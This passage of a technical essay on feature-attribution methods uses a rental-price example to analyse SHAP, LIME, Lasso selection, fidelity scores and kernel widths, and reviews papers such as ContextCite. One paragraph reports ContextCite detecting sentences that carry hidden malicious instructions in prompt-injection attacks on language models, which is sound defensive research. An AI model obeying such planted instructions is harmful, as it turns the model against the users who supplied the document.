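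These results show that the weights can differ from the terms of even a very simple model. They are weaker evidence that SHAP calculates its contributions badly, because the "true" scores use a different reference point. For the linear firm, the test's "true" scores would be 8 for the days and 4 for the extra, while SHAP gives 2 and 3 with the four past rentals as background. Both calculations are exact, but the order is reversed, so the rank correlation is −1.

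If the firm standardized its features first, every average would be zero and the two sets of scores would agree. This may partly explain why data preparation affected the measured accuracy so much. In the larger study, numerical features were standardized, but categorical features became columns of zeros and ones whose averages were not zero. Accuracy on both classifiers tended to fall as the number of categorical features rose.

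The comparison between SHAP and LPI is also hard to interpret. In a linear model, LPI's score equals SHAP's contribution with the opposite sign if both use the same background data. Any difference in their accuracy on the log odds of a logistic regression must therefore come from the background data, the sampling or the software settings.

### Contributions and nearby changes

People often use contributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many models this can be no better than guessing. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

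- Completeness: local accuracy, with the average output over the background data as the constant.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP with the marginal average. SHAP with the conditional average can violate linearity when features are related, as it did for the linear firm.

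The theorem also assumes that some background values lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It further assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with a wide choice of piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second assumption.

Two hypothetical rental firms base their prices only on the number of days. Both charge 4 for a typical 2-day rental and 8 for the customer's 4-day rental. The first always charges 2 per day. The second charges 10 for 3 days, then takes off 2 for each further day to encourage longer rentals. With the typical rental as the reference, completeness gives the number of days a contribution of 8 − 4 = 4 at both firms. But a fifth day would raise the price by 2 at the first firm and lower it by 2 at the second, so the contribution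 cannot show whether an extra day would raise or lower the price.

The proof generalizes this example. We let the model depend only on the feature in question, choose any behaviour near x, and change the model further from x until the average background output has the value we want. By completeness, the contribution is f(x) minus that average, so it can be any number. By linearity, the same argument works when there are other features.

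Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that decides between two possible behaviours using only the contributions. Suppose the test has to decide whether the price rises or falls with another day. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models whose price rises, that it correctly answers "rises". Its sensitivity is the corresponding probability for models whose price falls. The theorem says that

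specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based on the contributions can improve on this trade-off.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which may not arise in trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways. First, they consider simple models of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable background, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models.

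They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained the predictions for 20 test examples. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more. The other was to identify the features the output was especially sensitive to. They checked the answers by moving each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range.

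SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments used a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise around x, much as C-LIME does, so the results do not apply to the default version with bins.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, which do not meet its second assumption and whose contributions can reveal the coefficients. Gradients are another exception, because they are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem also covers only contributions for a single input. If the customer could also see the contribution for a five-day rental, which would be 6 at the first firm and 2 at the second, she could tell the firms apart.

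Defenders of SHAP can reply that the contribution of 4 correctly explains why the customer pays 8 rather than 4 at both firms, and was never meant to predict the price of a fifth day. This is a good defence of the method, but many people use contributions to predict changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

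To answer questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. The rental customer needs only one query, with the rental length set to 5 days. Larger problems can take many more. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a model responds to any of ten pixels. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect a response with more than 90% probability and no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change too steeply.

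### High scores for irrelevant features

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors argue that Shapley values are a flawed measure of importance even when calculated exactly. They define relevance using logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

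*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the model returns 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees that prediction whatever the value of feature 1, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.1719, which is larger in absolute value than the −0.1198 each relevant feature gets.

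These values use the average output over all 16 possible inputs to represent absent features. The model can return 1 only when feature 1 is 0, so learning that feature 1 is 0 raises the average from 3/16 to 3/8. If we know that the other three features are 0, learning feature 1 adds nothing. The Shapley value averages over both situations, so feature 1 gets a positive score.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of the functions, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. The problem looks less common if we count inputs instead of functions. Among more than a million combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 105,184 (about 10%) and had the largest score in 1,664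 (less than 0.2%). *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument to functions with any larger number of features.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) looks for the same problem in published decision trees. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs in a medical tree and 82 of 486 in a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. The paper also reports similar cases in classifiers built from five public datasets, for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested.

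They also built a classifier that returns class 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and some other class whenever it is 0. For one input in class 1, this feature gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, although it determines the prediction on its own. The other two features are irrelevant, yet they get about 0.17 and −0.5. The scores come from averaging the class numbers, which include 0, 2, 5 and 8. If these numbers only label categories, their average is meaningless, and explaining the probability of class 1 instead would avoid the problem. If they are real quantities, such as prices, the average makes sense and the scores explain how the output differs from it.

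The main reply to the critique is that relevance and contribution are different and need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva answered that they could see no meaning for such contribution scores that would not mislead people. They added that changing a prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature, since the smallest set of changes that alters the prediction never includes one.

Their own medical tree suggests what an irrelevant feature's score could mean. The tree assigns one patient to class 1, and his age and the zone where he lives are enough to guarantee this. His lack of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant, but it scores −0.1428, while the zone scores only 0.0449. For some other patients, petechiae alone are enough for class 1, so their absence makes class 1 less likely on average. The negative score therefore represents evidence against class 1,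 which other features outweighed. A doctor might well want to know about this evidence, but could not tell from the absolute value that it counted against class 1.

Changing the background values might not remove the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva report that fixed baselines made it worse in their initial experiments. The four-feature example is consistent with this, since a baseline of four ones gives the irrelevant feature 0.25 and each of the others about −0.08.

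The critics also argue that a single counterexample can refute a theory. Their examples refute the claim that Shapley values always rank relevant features above irrelevant ones. But the usual premises guarantee a score of zero only for features that the model never uses, and the model in the four-feature example uses feature 1 for other inputs. The critique is therefore strongest against people who use Shapley values to find which features determine a particular prediction.

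Several later papers keep the Shapley formula but change v(S), the value given to each set of features. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a version that replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction for x and 0 otherwise. This corrects the example with the class numbers, where the first feature now gets all the credit. It doesn't help with the four-feature example, because with only two possible outputs the change only reverses the signs.

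The more radical change in *The Explanation Game* (2025) gives credit to a feature when adding it to a set makes that set sufficient. In the four-feature example, a set is sufficient only if it contains features 2, 3 and 4, so each of these gets 1/3 and feature 1 gets zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that a feature's score of this kind is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. It also proves that these scores are NP-hard to compute for a class of logical circuits, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Ordinary Shapley values for the same circuits can be computed efficiently.

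## When only some features get a non-zero weight

Most local linear explanations show only a few features. A chart from the LIME package shows ten by default, although a text may contain thousands of words. The other features have a weight of zero or don't appear at all. The model may ignore these features, as many readers assume, but a zero can have several other causes, some of which have more to do with the explanation method than with the model.

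### Where zeros come from

Suppose the rental program also receives the colour of the car but never uses it. Our customer with 4 days and 1 extra could then see four kinds of zero.

| Source of the zero | Rental example | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the feature | The colour has a weight of 0 | Changing only the colour never changes a price |
| The feature equals its background value | Compared with a typical rental of 2 days and 1 extra, her extra contributes 0 | The extra does not explain why she pays more than the typical customer |
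| The fitting procedure removed it | A one-feature formula keeps the extras and gives the days 0 | The procedure found the extras more useful for the fit |
| The display cut it off | A chart with room for one bar shows 6 for the days and leaves out the 2 for the extra | The missing contribution is no larger than the smallest bar |

The last conclusion assumes that the chart sorts its bars by absolute value.

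These zeros look alike, so she needs to know how the software produced them. If it compared her booking with a typical one, she can query the program with 2 extras to see whether they affect the price. If she suspects that the fitting procedure caused the zero, she can ask for a formula with every feature and see whether the weight becomes non-zero. A display can also show what it leaves out, as SHAP's waterfall chart does by adding up the remaining contributions in a final bar.

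Confirming that a model ignores a feature is harder. Queries near one booking can't rule out an effect elsewhere, and a weight can be zero because the feature's effects average out, as in LIME's five-bin case. An ignored feature can also get a non-zero weight, from sampling noise in LIME or through a related feature under the conditional average.

### Why Lasso gives exact zeros

The usual way to remove features during a fit is Lasso regression, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights. Take the noisy bookings with 4 + u days and 1 + v extras, where u and v are independent and have a variance of 1. Lasso minimizes

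½ · (average squared error) + λ · (|w_days| + |w_extras|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression penalizes the squares instead:

½ · (average squared error) + ½λ · (w_days² + w_extras²)

With λ = 3, the results are:

| Fit | Extras | Days |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Ridge | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lasso | 1 | 0 |

When both weights are zero, the slope for the days is 2, so raising their weight reduces the error term at a rate of 2 per unit of weight at first, and more slowly as the weight grows. The Lasso penalty rises at a rate of 3 from the start, which is faster than the error falls, so the weight stays at exactly 0. For the extras, the error falls at a rate of 4 at first. This rate drops to 3, equal to the penalty's, when the weight reaches 1, so the weight stops there.

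The ridge penalty rises at a rate of 3w, which is zero when the weight w is zero. A small step away from zero therefore adds almost no penalty, so any feature with a non-zero slope gets a non-zero weight. For the days, the gain and the penalty rise at the same rate when 2 − w = 3w, so the weight is 0.5.

If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, ridge divides each slope by 1 + λ, while Lasso moves it towards zero by λ and stops at zero. A zero from Lasso then means the slope is between −λ and λ. Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, so a customer who took the weight of 1 for the price of another extra would be wrong by 3.

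### How the software chooses features

A hard limit of K features avoids the shrinkage but is difficult to apply exactly. With 100 features and K = 5, there are about 75 million sets to compare, so most software uses an approximate method.

K-LASSO, which Ribeiro and colleagues used in the original LIME paper, starts with a penalty λ so high that every weight is zero, then lowers it. In the rental example, the extras get a non-zero weight when λ falls below 4, and the days when it falls below 2. With K = 1, K-LASSO selects only the extras and refits them without the penalty, which restores their weight to 4.

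Forward selection starts with only a constant and adds one feature at a time, choosing whichever reduces the error most. For the noisy bookings, the average squared error is 21 with only the constant. Adding the days alone reduces it to 17, and adding the extras alone reduces it to 5, so forward selection adds the extras first.

Forward selection can miss features that are useful only together. The earlier rental-car model subtracts the pick-up odometer reading from the return reading. If the altered inputs come from past rentals, the number of days may predict the distance better than either reading alone. With K = 2, forward selection would then choose the number of days first and could add only one reading, although the two readings together give the exact distance.

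A third shortcut fits all the features at once, keeps the K with the highest absolute weights and refits using only those. It is fast, but a feature's weight in the full formula may not reflect how useful it is in a formula with only K features.

The LIME package offers all three methods. Its default setting, "auto", uses forward selection for up to six features and the highest weights for more than six. The default number of features is ten, so the default settings do not use K-LASSO, which users have to request as "lasso_path".

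The package's highest-weights option multiplies each weight by the feature's value in the explained input before ranking the features. With bins, all these values are 1, so the ranking doesn't change. Without bins, the package measures each value from the average of the training data, so a feature exactly at its average ranks last however steep its slope. If a customer books 7 days and past rentals also average 7, her explanation could leave out the number of days.

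SHAP's model-agnostic explainer, KernelExplainer, has a similar option, "l1_reg", which selects features with a Lasso-type procedure and then solves the Kernel SHAP regression for those features only. Users can set the number of features or the penalty, or let a statistical criterion balance the error against the number of features. Recent releases keep ten features by default. Older ones selected features only when they had sampled less than a fifth of all possible feature sets. Upgrading can therefore change which features get a zero weight, even if the script stays the same. Anyone who wants an estimate for every feature of a model with many features has to turn the option off.

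### Cutting a formula to one feature

With K = 1, the two main kinds of explanation keep different features. The linear proxy model, −4 + 2·days + 4·extras, keeps the extras because they have the steeper slope. The additive attribution with a baseline of zeros keeps the days because they contribute 6 of the 8. The remaining feature's final weight depends on whether the software refits it.

| One-feature explanation | Formula | Price for the actual booking |
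|---|---|---|
| Proxy, cut | −4 + 4·extras | 0 |
| Proxy, refitted | 4 + 4·extras | 8 |
| Attribution, cut | 6 × (days present) | 6 |
| Attribution, refitted | 8 × (days present) | 8 |

Deleting the days from the proxy has the same effect as setting them to zero, but the constant of −4 is correct only when the days are included. Refitting adds the four days' contribution of 8 to the constant. The new formula is right for the actual booking but gives the same price for any number of days, so it predicts 8 for a five-day booking when the program charges 10.

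How much error cutting a feature adds depends partly on how we write the formula. In terms of changes from the booking, the proxy is 8 + 2u + 4v. Deleting the days term, 2u, leaves 8 + 4v, which is the same formula we would get by refitting, because u averages zero and is uncorrelated with v. An on/off formula usually needs the refit because zeros and ones don't average zero.

Neither choice is fully satisfactory for an attribution. The cut version violates local accuracy because 6 is not the price. The refitted version satisfies local accuracy, but it adds the extra's 2 to the days, whose Shapley value is still 6. A chart that shows 6 for the days and 2 for "other features" keeps both numbers correct.

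### Features that carry the same information

Selection becomes unreliable when two features are almost interchangeable. Suppose the altered bookings come from past rentals and include the number of items on each customer's list, which always equals the number of extras. With a penalty of 3, Lasso requires only that the two weights add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 give the same error and the same penalty. The solution the software returns can depend on trivial details such as the order of the columns.

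Ridge gives the extras and their copy 0.8 each, because the sum of the squared weights is smallest when the weight is split evenly. The days still get 0.5. If we then kept only the two features with the highest weights, we would keep the extras and their copy and leave out the days.

When the features are strongly correlated but not identical, sampling noise can determine which one gets a non-zero weight, and the result may change from run to run. A zero weight for the items would then mean only that they add little once the extras are in the formula.

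LIME's default sampling avoids this problem by changing each feature independently. It can generate a booking with 2 extras and 1 item, which is impossible in practice but would show that the program reads only the extras.

### How large K should be

One way to choose K is to see how much each additional feature improves the fit. For the noisy bookings, the average squared error falls from 21 with no features to 5 with one and 1 with two. The remaining error comes from multiplying the days by the extras, so no linear formula can remove it. If there were a third feature and adding it left the error at 1, there would be no reason to include it.

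The other limit is how many features the reader can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant K in each experiment, but suggested that it could be as large as the user can handle or differ between inputs. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research in which people kept about seven items in short-term memory but could process only four or five interacting ones. This supports a small K, though it doesn't establish the right number for a particular explanation. K also limits the number of columns rather than the number of attributes people think about. If the software turns rental length into four yes-or-no columns, that one attribute could account for most of the K columns.

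### Sparse formulas that match the prediction

Koriche and colleagues look for formulas that use at most K features and equal f exactly at x. They call the second condition anchoring, which amounts to local accuracy. LIME uses at most K features but may not match f(x), while Shapley values match f(x) but usually give every feature a weight. SHAP's selection option can satisfy both conditions, but the results are then no longer the original Shapley values.

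In this framework, each feature is a statement that is true (+1) or false (−1), and the constant counts towards the budget K. In one example, a loan has an interest rate of 8%. With K = 2, the explanation is that a low debt-to-income ratio takes 3 percentage points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11.

Koriche and colleagues judge a formula by its *relevance error*, the average squared difference between f(z) and f(x) over the altered inputs z for which g gives the same output as for x. (They also divide by 4, which we can ignore here.) The refitted rental formula, 4 + 4·extras, gives 8 for every booking with one extra, so it treats all of them as equivalent to the customer's, although their actual prices vary with the number of days, which the formula leaves out. For the noisy bookings, the relevance error is 4 if the formula keeps the extras and 16 if it keeps the days.

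Finding the formula with the lowest relevance error is intractable in general for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimize the *fidelity error*, the average squared difference between g and f over the whole neighbourhood, and prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^K × fidelity error

σ controls how tightly the altered inputs cluster around x. At σ = 1, about 27% of the features change in a typical altered input. With K = 5, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2.

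The proof is short:

1. Consider only the altered inputs for which g gives the same output as for x. Because of anchoring, that output is f(x), so the difference between f(z) and f(x) is just the error of g at z.
2. The average error on these inputs can't exceed the average error on all inputs divided by the probability of drawing one of them.
3. An altered input certainly belongs to this group if all the selected features keep their values from x. The probability of that is at least 1 / (1 + e^(−σ))^K.

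The first step fails for a formula that doesn't match f(x), so the guarantee does not cover LIME.

Koriche and colleagues tested two algorithms. One uses an integer-programming solver, which finds the exact solution if it has enough time. The other repeatedly takes a step that lowers the error, then moves to the nearest formula that satisfies the budget and the anchoring condition. They trained small neural networks on 16 public datasets and explained ten predictions from each, with K = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 altered inputs. The table shows results for five of the datasets, using integer programming for the anchored formulas.

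| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets, which is unsurprising because it can choose from more formulas. Its advantage also grew with the gap between its output at x and the true prediction f(x) (correlation 0.92). LIME's output differed from f(x) in all 160 cases, and the average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 on a scale from −1 to 1. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap was more than 1, half the distance between the two labels.

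The anchored formulas had lower relevance error than LIME on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. LIME's error was typically about 1.3 times as high. However, the results varied widely between the ten inputs from each dataset, and the new methods were designed to improve relevance.

Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's higher relevance error to its failure to match f(x). I think this is only part of the explanation. We could make LIME's formula match f(x) by adjusting its constant, but this would shift all its outputs equally. The formula would still treat the same inputs as equivalent to x, so its relevance error would not change. The anchored methods must have found better features or weights, perhaps because their fit had to account for the prediction at x.

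The two anchored algorithms gave nearly identical results but differed in speed. The approximate one took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation, even with 1,652 columns. Within its two-minute limit, the exact solver proved its answer optimal for every input with up to 69 columns, but for only 2 of the 60 inputs with 149 or more. Its theoretical guarantee requires about 2.9 million altered inputs with 100 features, K = 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, far more than the methods needed in practice. In the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of altered inputs, the relevance error levelled off at 1,000 to 5,000.

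### Finding the sentences behind an answer

Sparse linear formulas can also show which parts of a document a language model used to answer a question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, treat each sentence of the supplied text, or context, as a feature that is present or absent. Their method works as follows:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
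2. Calculate the probability that the model would produce its original answer from the shortened context.
3. Convert this probability to log odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
4. Repeat with other random selections, and fit a linear formula by Lasso with a penalty of 0.01. Each sentence's weight is its score.

*TracLLM* (2025) describes ContextCite as a version of LIME whose kernel counts every altered copy equally. Unlike K-LASSO, ContextCite fixes the penalty rather than the number of features, so the number of non-zero weights can differ between answers.

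In one example, the Llama-3-8B model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 shortened contexts and found that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, because infinitely many formulas fit those results perfectly. Lasso can still find a good formula if only a few sentences matter.

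Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. Often only a few sentences were relevant, even when the context was long. When fitted to few shortened contexts, Lasso also predicted the effect of new removals more accurately than least squares did.

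The small number of queries makes a zero weight weak evidence about a sentence's effect. A Lasso fit to 32 results needs at most 32 non-zero weights, so at least 66 of the 98 sentences will normally get a zero regardless of how they affect the model's output. With a very large number of queries, a penalty of 0.01 would remove only sentences that change the log odds by less than about 0.04, so a zero would be good evidence that a sentence has little effect on its own.

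For the main evaluation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, whose contexts averaged between 32 and 166 sentences. They attributed answers from Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, and measured how much the probability of each statement fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and sentence similarity to the answer. It also matched or beat removing one sentence at a time, which takes one query per sentence.

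The method can also help find malicious instructions hidden in a document. ContextCite gave the highest score to the sentence with the hidden instruction in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of a similarly small set of computer-generated ones. These results are good, but the targets are easy to find because a successful attack is by definition a sentence with a large effect on the answer.

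Later work has kept most of the design. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies it to single tokens (words or parts of words) with the same penalty. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version that uses up to 1,000 altered prompts and chooses the penalty by cross-validation, testing each candidate on data left out of the fit.

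Other results suggest that sparsity works less well in longer material. In the *TracLLM* experiments, LIME and ContextCite performed worse than the best methods at tracing answers back to long contexts. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses ContextCite with 64 queries to trace statements through conversations in which a model acts as an agent. Retrieval by similarity of meaning reached far back in the conversation but often got the structure wrong, while ContextCite on its own got the structure right more often but didn't reach as far back. *Tokengeist* suggests that the likely cause is the sparsity of the formula.

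*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) argues that fitted formulas have no accuracy guarantee and can fail when parts of the context interact. Its method instead estimates the model's output after removing each part separately. The number of model evaluations depends on the allowed error, not the prompt's length. The method's accuracy guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly enough as parts of the prompt are gradually removed. The method also uses the model's gradients, so it needs more access to the model than ContextCite does.

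Removing sentences one at a time can miss a sentence that matters, even if every result is perfectly accurate. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log odds of the answer are 4 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so each gets a score of 0. ContextCite sometimes removes both, so the log odds average 4 when a given sentence is present and 2 when it is absent. With enough queries, each sentence gets a weight of about 2.

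## Where the linear formula matches the model

A local linear explanation can match the model exactly at the explained input, closely on nearby inputs, or on inputs far away, but none of these guarantees the others. A formula that gives 8 for every booking is exact for the customer with 4 days and 1 extra, but useless for any other booking. A least-squares fit can be close to the program over a range of bookings and still get her price wrong. Even a formula that is exact for her booking and close for similar ones can be badly wrong for a customer who books ten days and five extras.

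### Measuring local fidelity

Local fidelity is how closely g predicts f over a stated neighbourhood of x. The most direct measure is the weighted error:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)

Here π is the kernel, and the sums run over the altered inputs. This is the loss that LIME minimizes, divided by the total weight. It is in squared units of the output, so no single value is good for every model. It also may not distinguish rare large errors from frequent small ones. A formula that is wrong by 10 on one altered input in a hundred, and exact on the rest, gets the same score as one that is wrong by 1 on all of them.

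R² removes the units by comparing the error with the variation in f:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − average of f)²

R² is 1 for a perfect formula, 0 for a constant equal to the average output, and negative for anything worse than that constant. It can be misleading when f hardly varies near x. If a firm's charges for nearby bookings all fall within a cent of 8 and vary erratically, the best linear formula may have an R² near 0 even though it is never wrong by more than a cent or two.

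For a classifier, one can also count how often f and g give the same label. Label agreement ignores the size of the errors and is easy to achieve when labels rarely change. Suppose the firm labels every booking that costs at least 30 "premium". If the altered bookings differ from the customer's by normally distributed noise of about one day and one extra, more than 99.9% of them cost less than 30. The formula that always gives 8 would agree with nearly all the labels.

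Scores also tend to be too high when g is tested on the same altered inputs it was fitted to. Han and colleagues recommend fitting g on some of the altered inputs and testing it on others, as is usual in machine learning. In 2022 they knew of no LIME implementation that did this. The risk is small with 5,000 altered inputs and ten weights, but considerable when each query to a language model is expensive and there are only a few dozen altered inputs.

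### How the error grows with distance

For the rental program, we can write down the error of the linear proxy model, −4 + 2·days + 4·extras, exactly:

f − g = (change in days) × (change in extras)

The formula's error is the change in days multiplied by the change in extras, both measured from 4 days and 1 extra. For a booking of 6 days and 3 extras, both changes are 2, so the error is 4. The program charges 24 and the formula gives 20. If only one feature changes, the error is zero, however large the change is. For 20 days and 1 extra, both the program and the formula give 40.

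Now let the altered bookings have independent, normally distributed changes with standard deviation σ. The linear part of the price, 2u + 4v, has a variance of 20σ², and the part that the formula misses, uv, has a variance of σ⁴. Therefore

R² = 20σ² / (20σ² + σ⁴) = 20 / (20 + σ²)

| σ | Typical error (root mean square) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.44 |

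Every row uses the same formula, which has the right slopes and the right price at x. Only the neighbourhood changes, so an R² of 0.44 or 0.95 means little unless we know how widely the altered inputs were spread.

For other smooth models there is a general limit on the error. If g has the slopes of f at x and matches its output there, then

|f(z) − g(z)| ≤ ½ · M · (distance from x to z)²

where M is the largest curvature of f between x and z, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope changes along any straight line. In the rental program M is 1. The booking of 6 days and 3 extras is at a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8, so the error can be at most 4, which is exactly what it is. For 6 days and 1 extra the limit is 2, but the actual error is 0.

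According to this bound, doubling the distance can quadruple the error. A linear formula works near x because the error shrinks much faster than the distance. But the bound requires a model without jumps or kinks, which rules out decision trees and random forests. It also requires a value for M, which someone who can only query the model does not have.

### Additive attribution between its two exact points

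The Shapley version of g, with a baseline of zeros, gives 6 for the days if present plus 2 for the extra if present. We can compare it with the program on all four on/off bookings:

| Features present | Program | Shapley formula | Equal-count fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Extra only | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Days only | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The Shapley formula is exact when all features are present or all are absent, because its kernel gives those two cases infinite weight, and it is wrong by 2 on the other two bookings. The last column is the ordinary least-squares fit, which weights all four bookings equally. It is wrong by 1 everywhere, including on the customer's own price, but its R² over the four bookings is 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the Shapley formula, because matching the model exactly at x leaves larger errors on other bookings.

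Despite its name, local accuracy does not guarantee accuracy near x. Contributions are likely to give wrong estimates of what the model would do with a feature removed, even in a two-feature example.

### What the kernel width does

In LIME, the kernel width controls how quickly an altered input's weight falls as it moves away from x. With the default bins for tabular data, a narrower kernel makes the explanation more local only in a limited sense, because the weight depends on whether each feature has left its bin, not on how far it has moved.

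When the kernel width is very large, every altered input counts almost equally, and Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the width then becomes redundant. They also state that all the weights approach zero when the width is very small, as happened in their experiment with a model trained on wine data. That claim seems to need a qualification, because their formula for linear models does not contain the width. The exact least-squares weights of a linear model therefore stay the same however narrow the kernel becomes.

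The likely cause of the vanishing weights is the ridge penalty in the software. With a narrow kernel, almost all the altered inputs have a negligible influence on the fit, while the penalty on large weights stays as strong as before. For the rental customer, with the four bins per feature used earlier, we can calculate both effects:

| Kernel width | Days | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | −11 | −7 |
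| Default | −10.6 | −6.6 |
| Very small, no penalty | −8 | −4 |
| Very small, with penalty | 0 | 0 |

With 5,000 altered inputs, the penalty already halves the weights at about a quarter of the default width. No width recovers the slopes of 2 and 4, because even the narrowest kernel compares the customer's bin with the average of the other three, which lie mostly above it.

A weight can change sign as the kernel widens. Suppose another firm charges 2 per day for bookings with one extra, and 40 minus 1 per day for all other bookings. With a very narrow kernel and no penalty, the comparison uses bookings that keep the customer's single extra. The customer's short rental lowers the price, so the number of days gets a weight of −8. With a very wide kernel, most of the bookings have some other number of extras, and the weight is +1. At the default width it is about −0.1, so the number of days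 seems not to matter.

Garreau and von Luxburg observed a change of sign in the wine experiment too. They call it worrying because a user who trusts the chart would read the same feature as raising the output at one width and lowering it at another. They recommend large widths, which avoid the range where the sign changes, and consider the default satisfactory. Larger widths make the weights more stable but less local.

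### Which width is the default

The package's code sets the default to 0.75·√F, the formula used earlier, where F is the number of features. Snyk's *How to use lime* reproduces this code, and *lime tabular* describes it. Garreau and von Luxburg instead give the default as √(0.75·F).

Other implementations deliberately use different kernel widths. According to *LIME and Neighborhood*, the R version of LIME uses √F. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, which wraps the Python package in a different interface, sets the width to 25 for any number of features. The table shows the effect of each width with ten features, using the Python package's kernel formula throughout.

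| Default | Width for ten features | Weight of an input outside all of x's bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75·√F (Python package) | 2.37 | 41% |
| √(0.75·F) (Garreau and von Luxburg) | 2.74 | 51% |
| √F (R version) | 3.16 | 61% |
| 25 (DIANNA) | 25 | 99% |

The slip in the formula matters little in practice, but a width of 25 effectively turns the kernel off for a table with ten columns. With larger inputs, the width can instead be too small. DEEL, a research programme on dependable AI, uses a default of 45 in its version of LIME and warns in its documentation that the width has to grow with the size of the input, because otherwise all the similarities will be close to 0. Two people who run LIME with default settings may therefore be using very different neighbourhoods.

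### Neighbourhoods of realistic inputs

A fidelity score measures how well g matches the model only on the inputs used to compute it, and some of these may be impossible. With σ = 5, more than half of the altered rental bookings have a negative number of days or extras, so the R² of 0.44 mostly reflects bookings that could never occur.

Ignoring the relations between features can also make the score too high. Suppose that among real bookings close to the customer's, longer rentals tend to have fewer extras, with a correlation of −0.8. For σ = 1, the best linear formula then has an R² of 0.81 over realistic bookings, compared with 0.95 over the independent samples that LIME uses. In realistic bookings, the effects of the days and the extras tend to cancel each other out in the linear part of the price, so the part that no linear formula can represent makes up a larger share of the variation.

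The shape of each feature's distribution also matters. Garreau and von Luxburg note that LIME's normal distributions are a poor fit for data with frequent extreme values, such as financial data.

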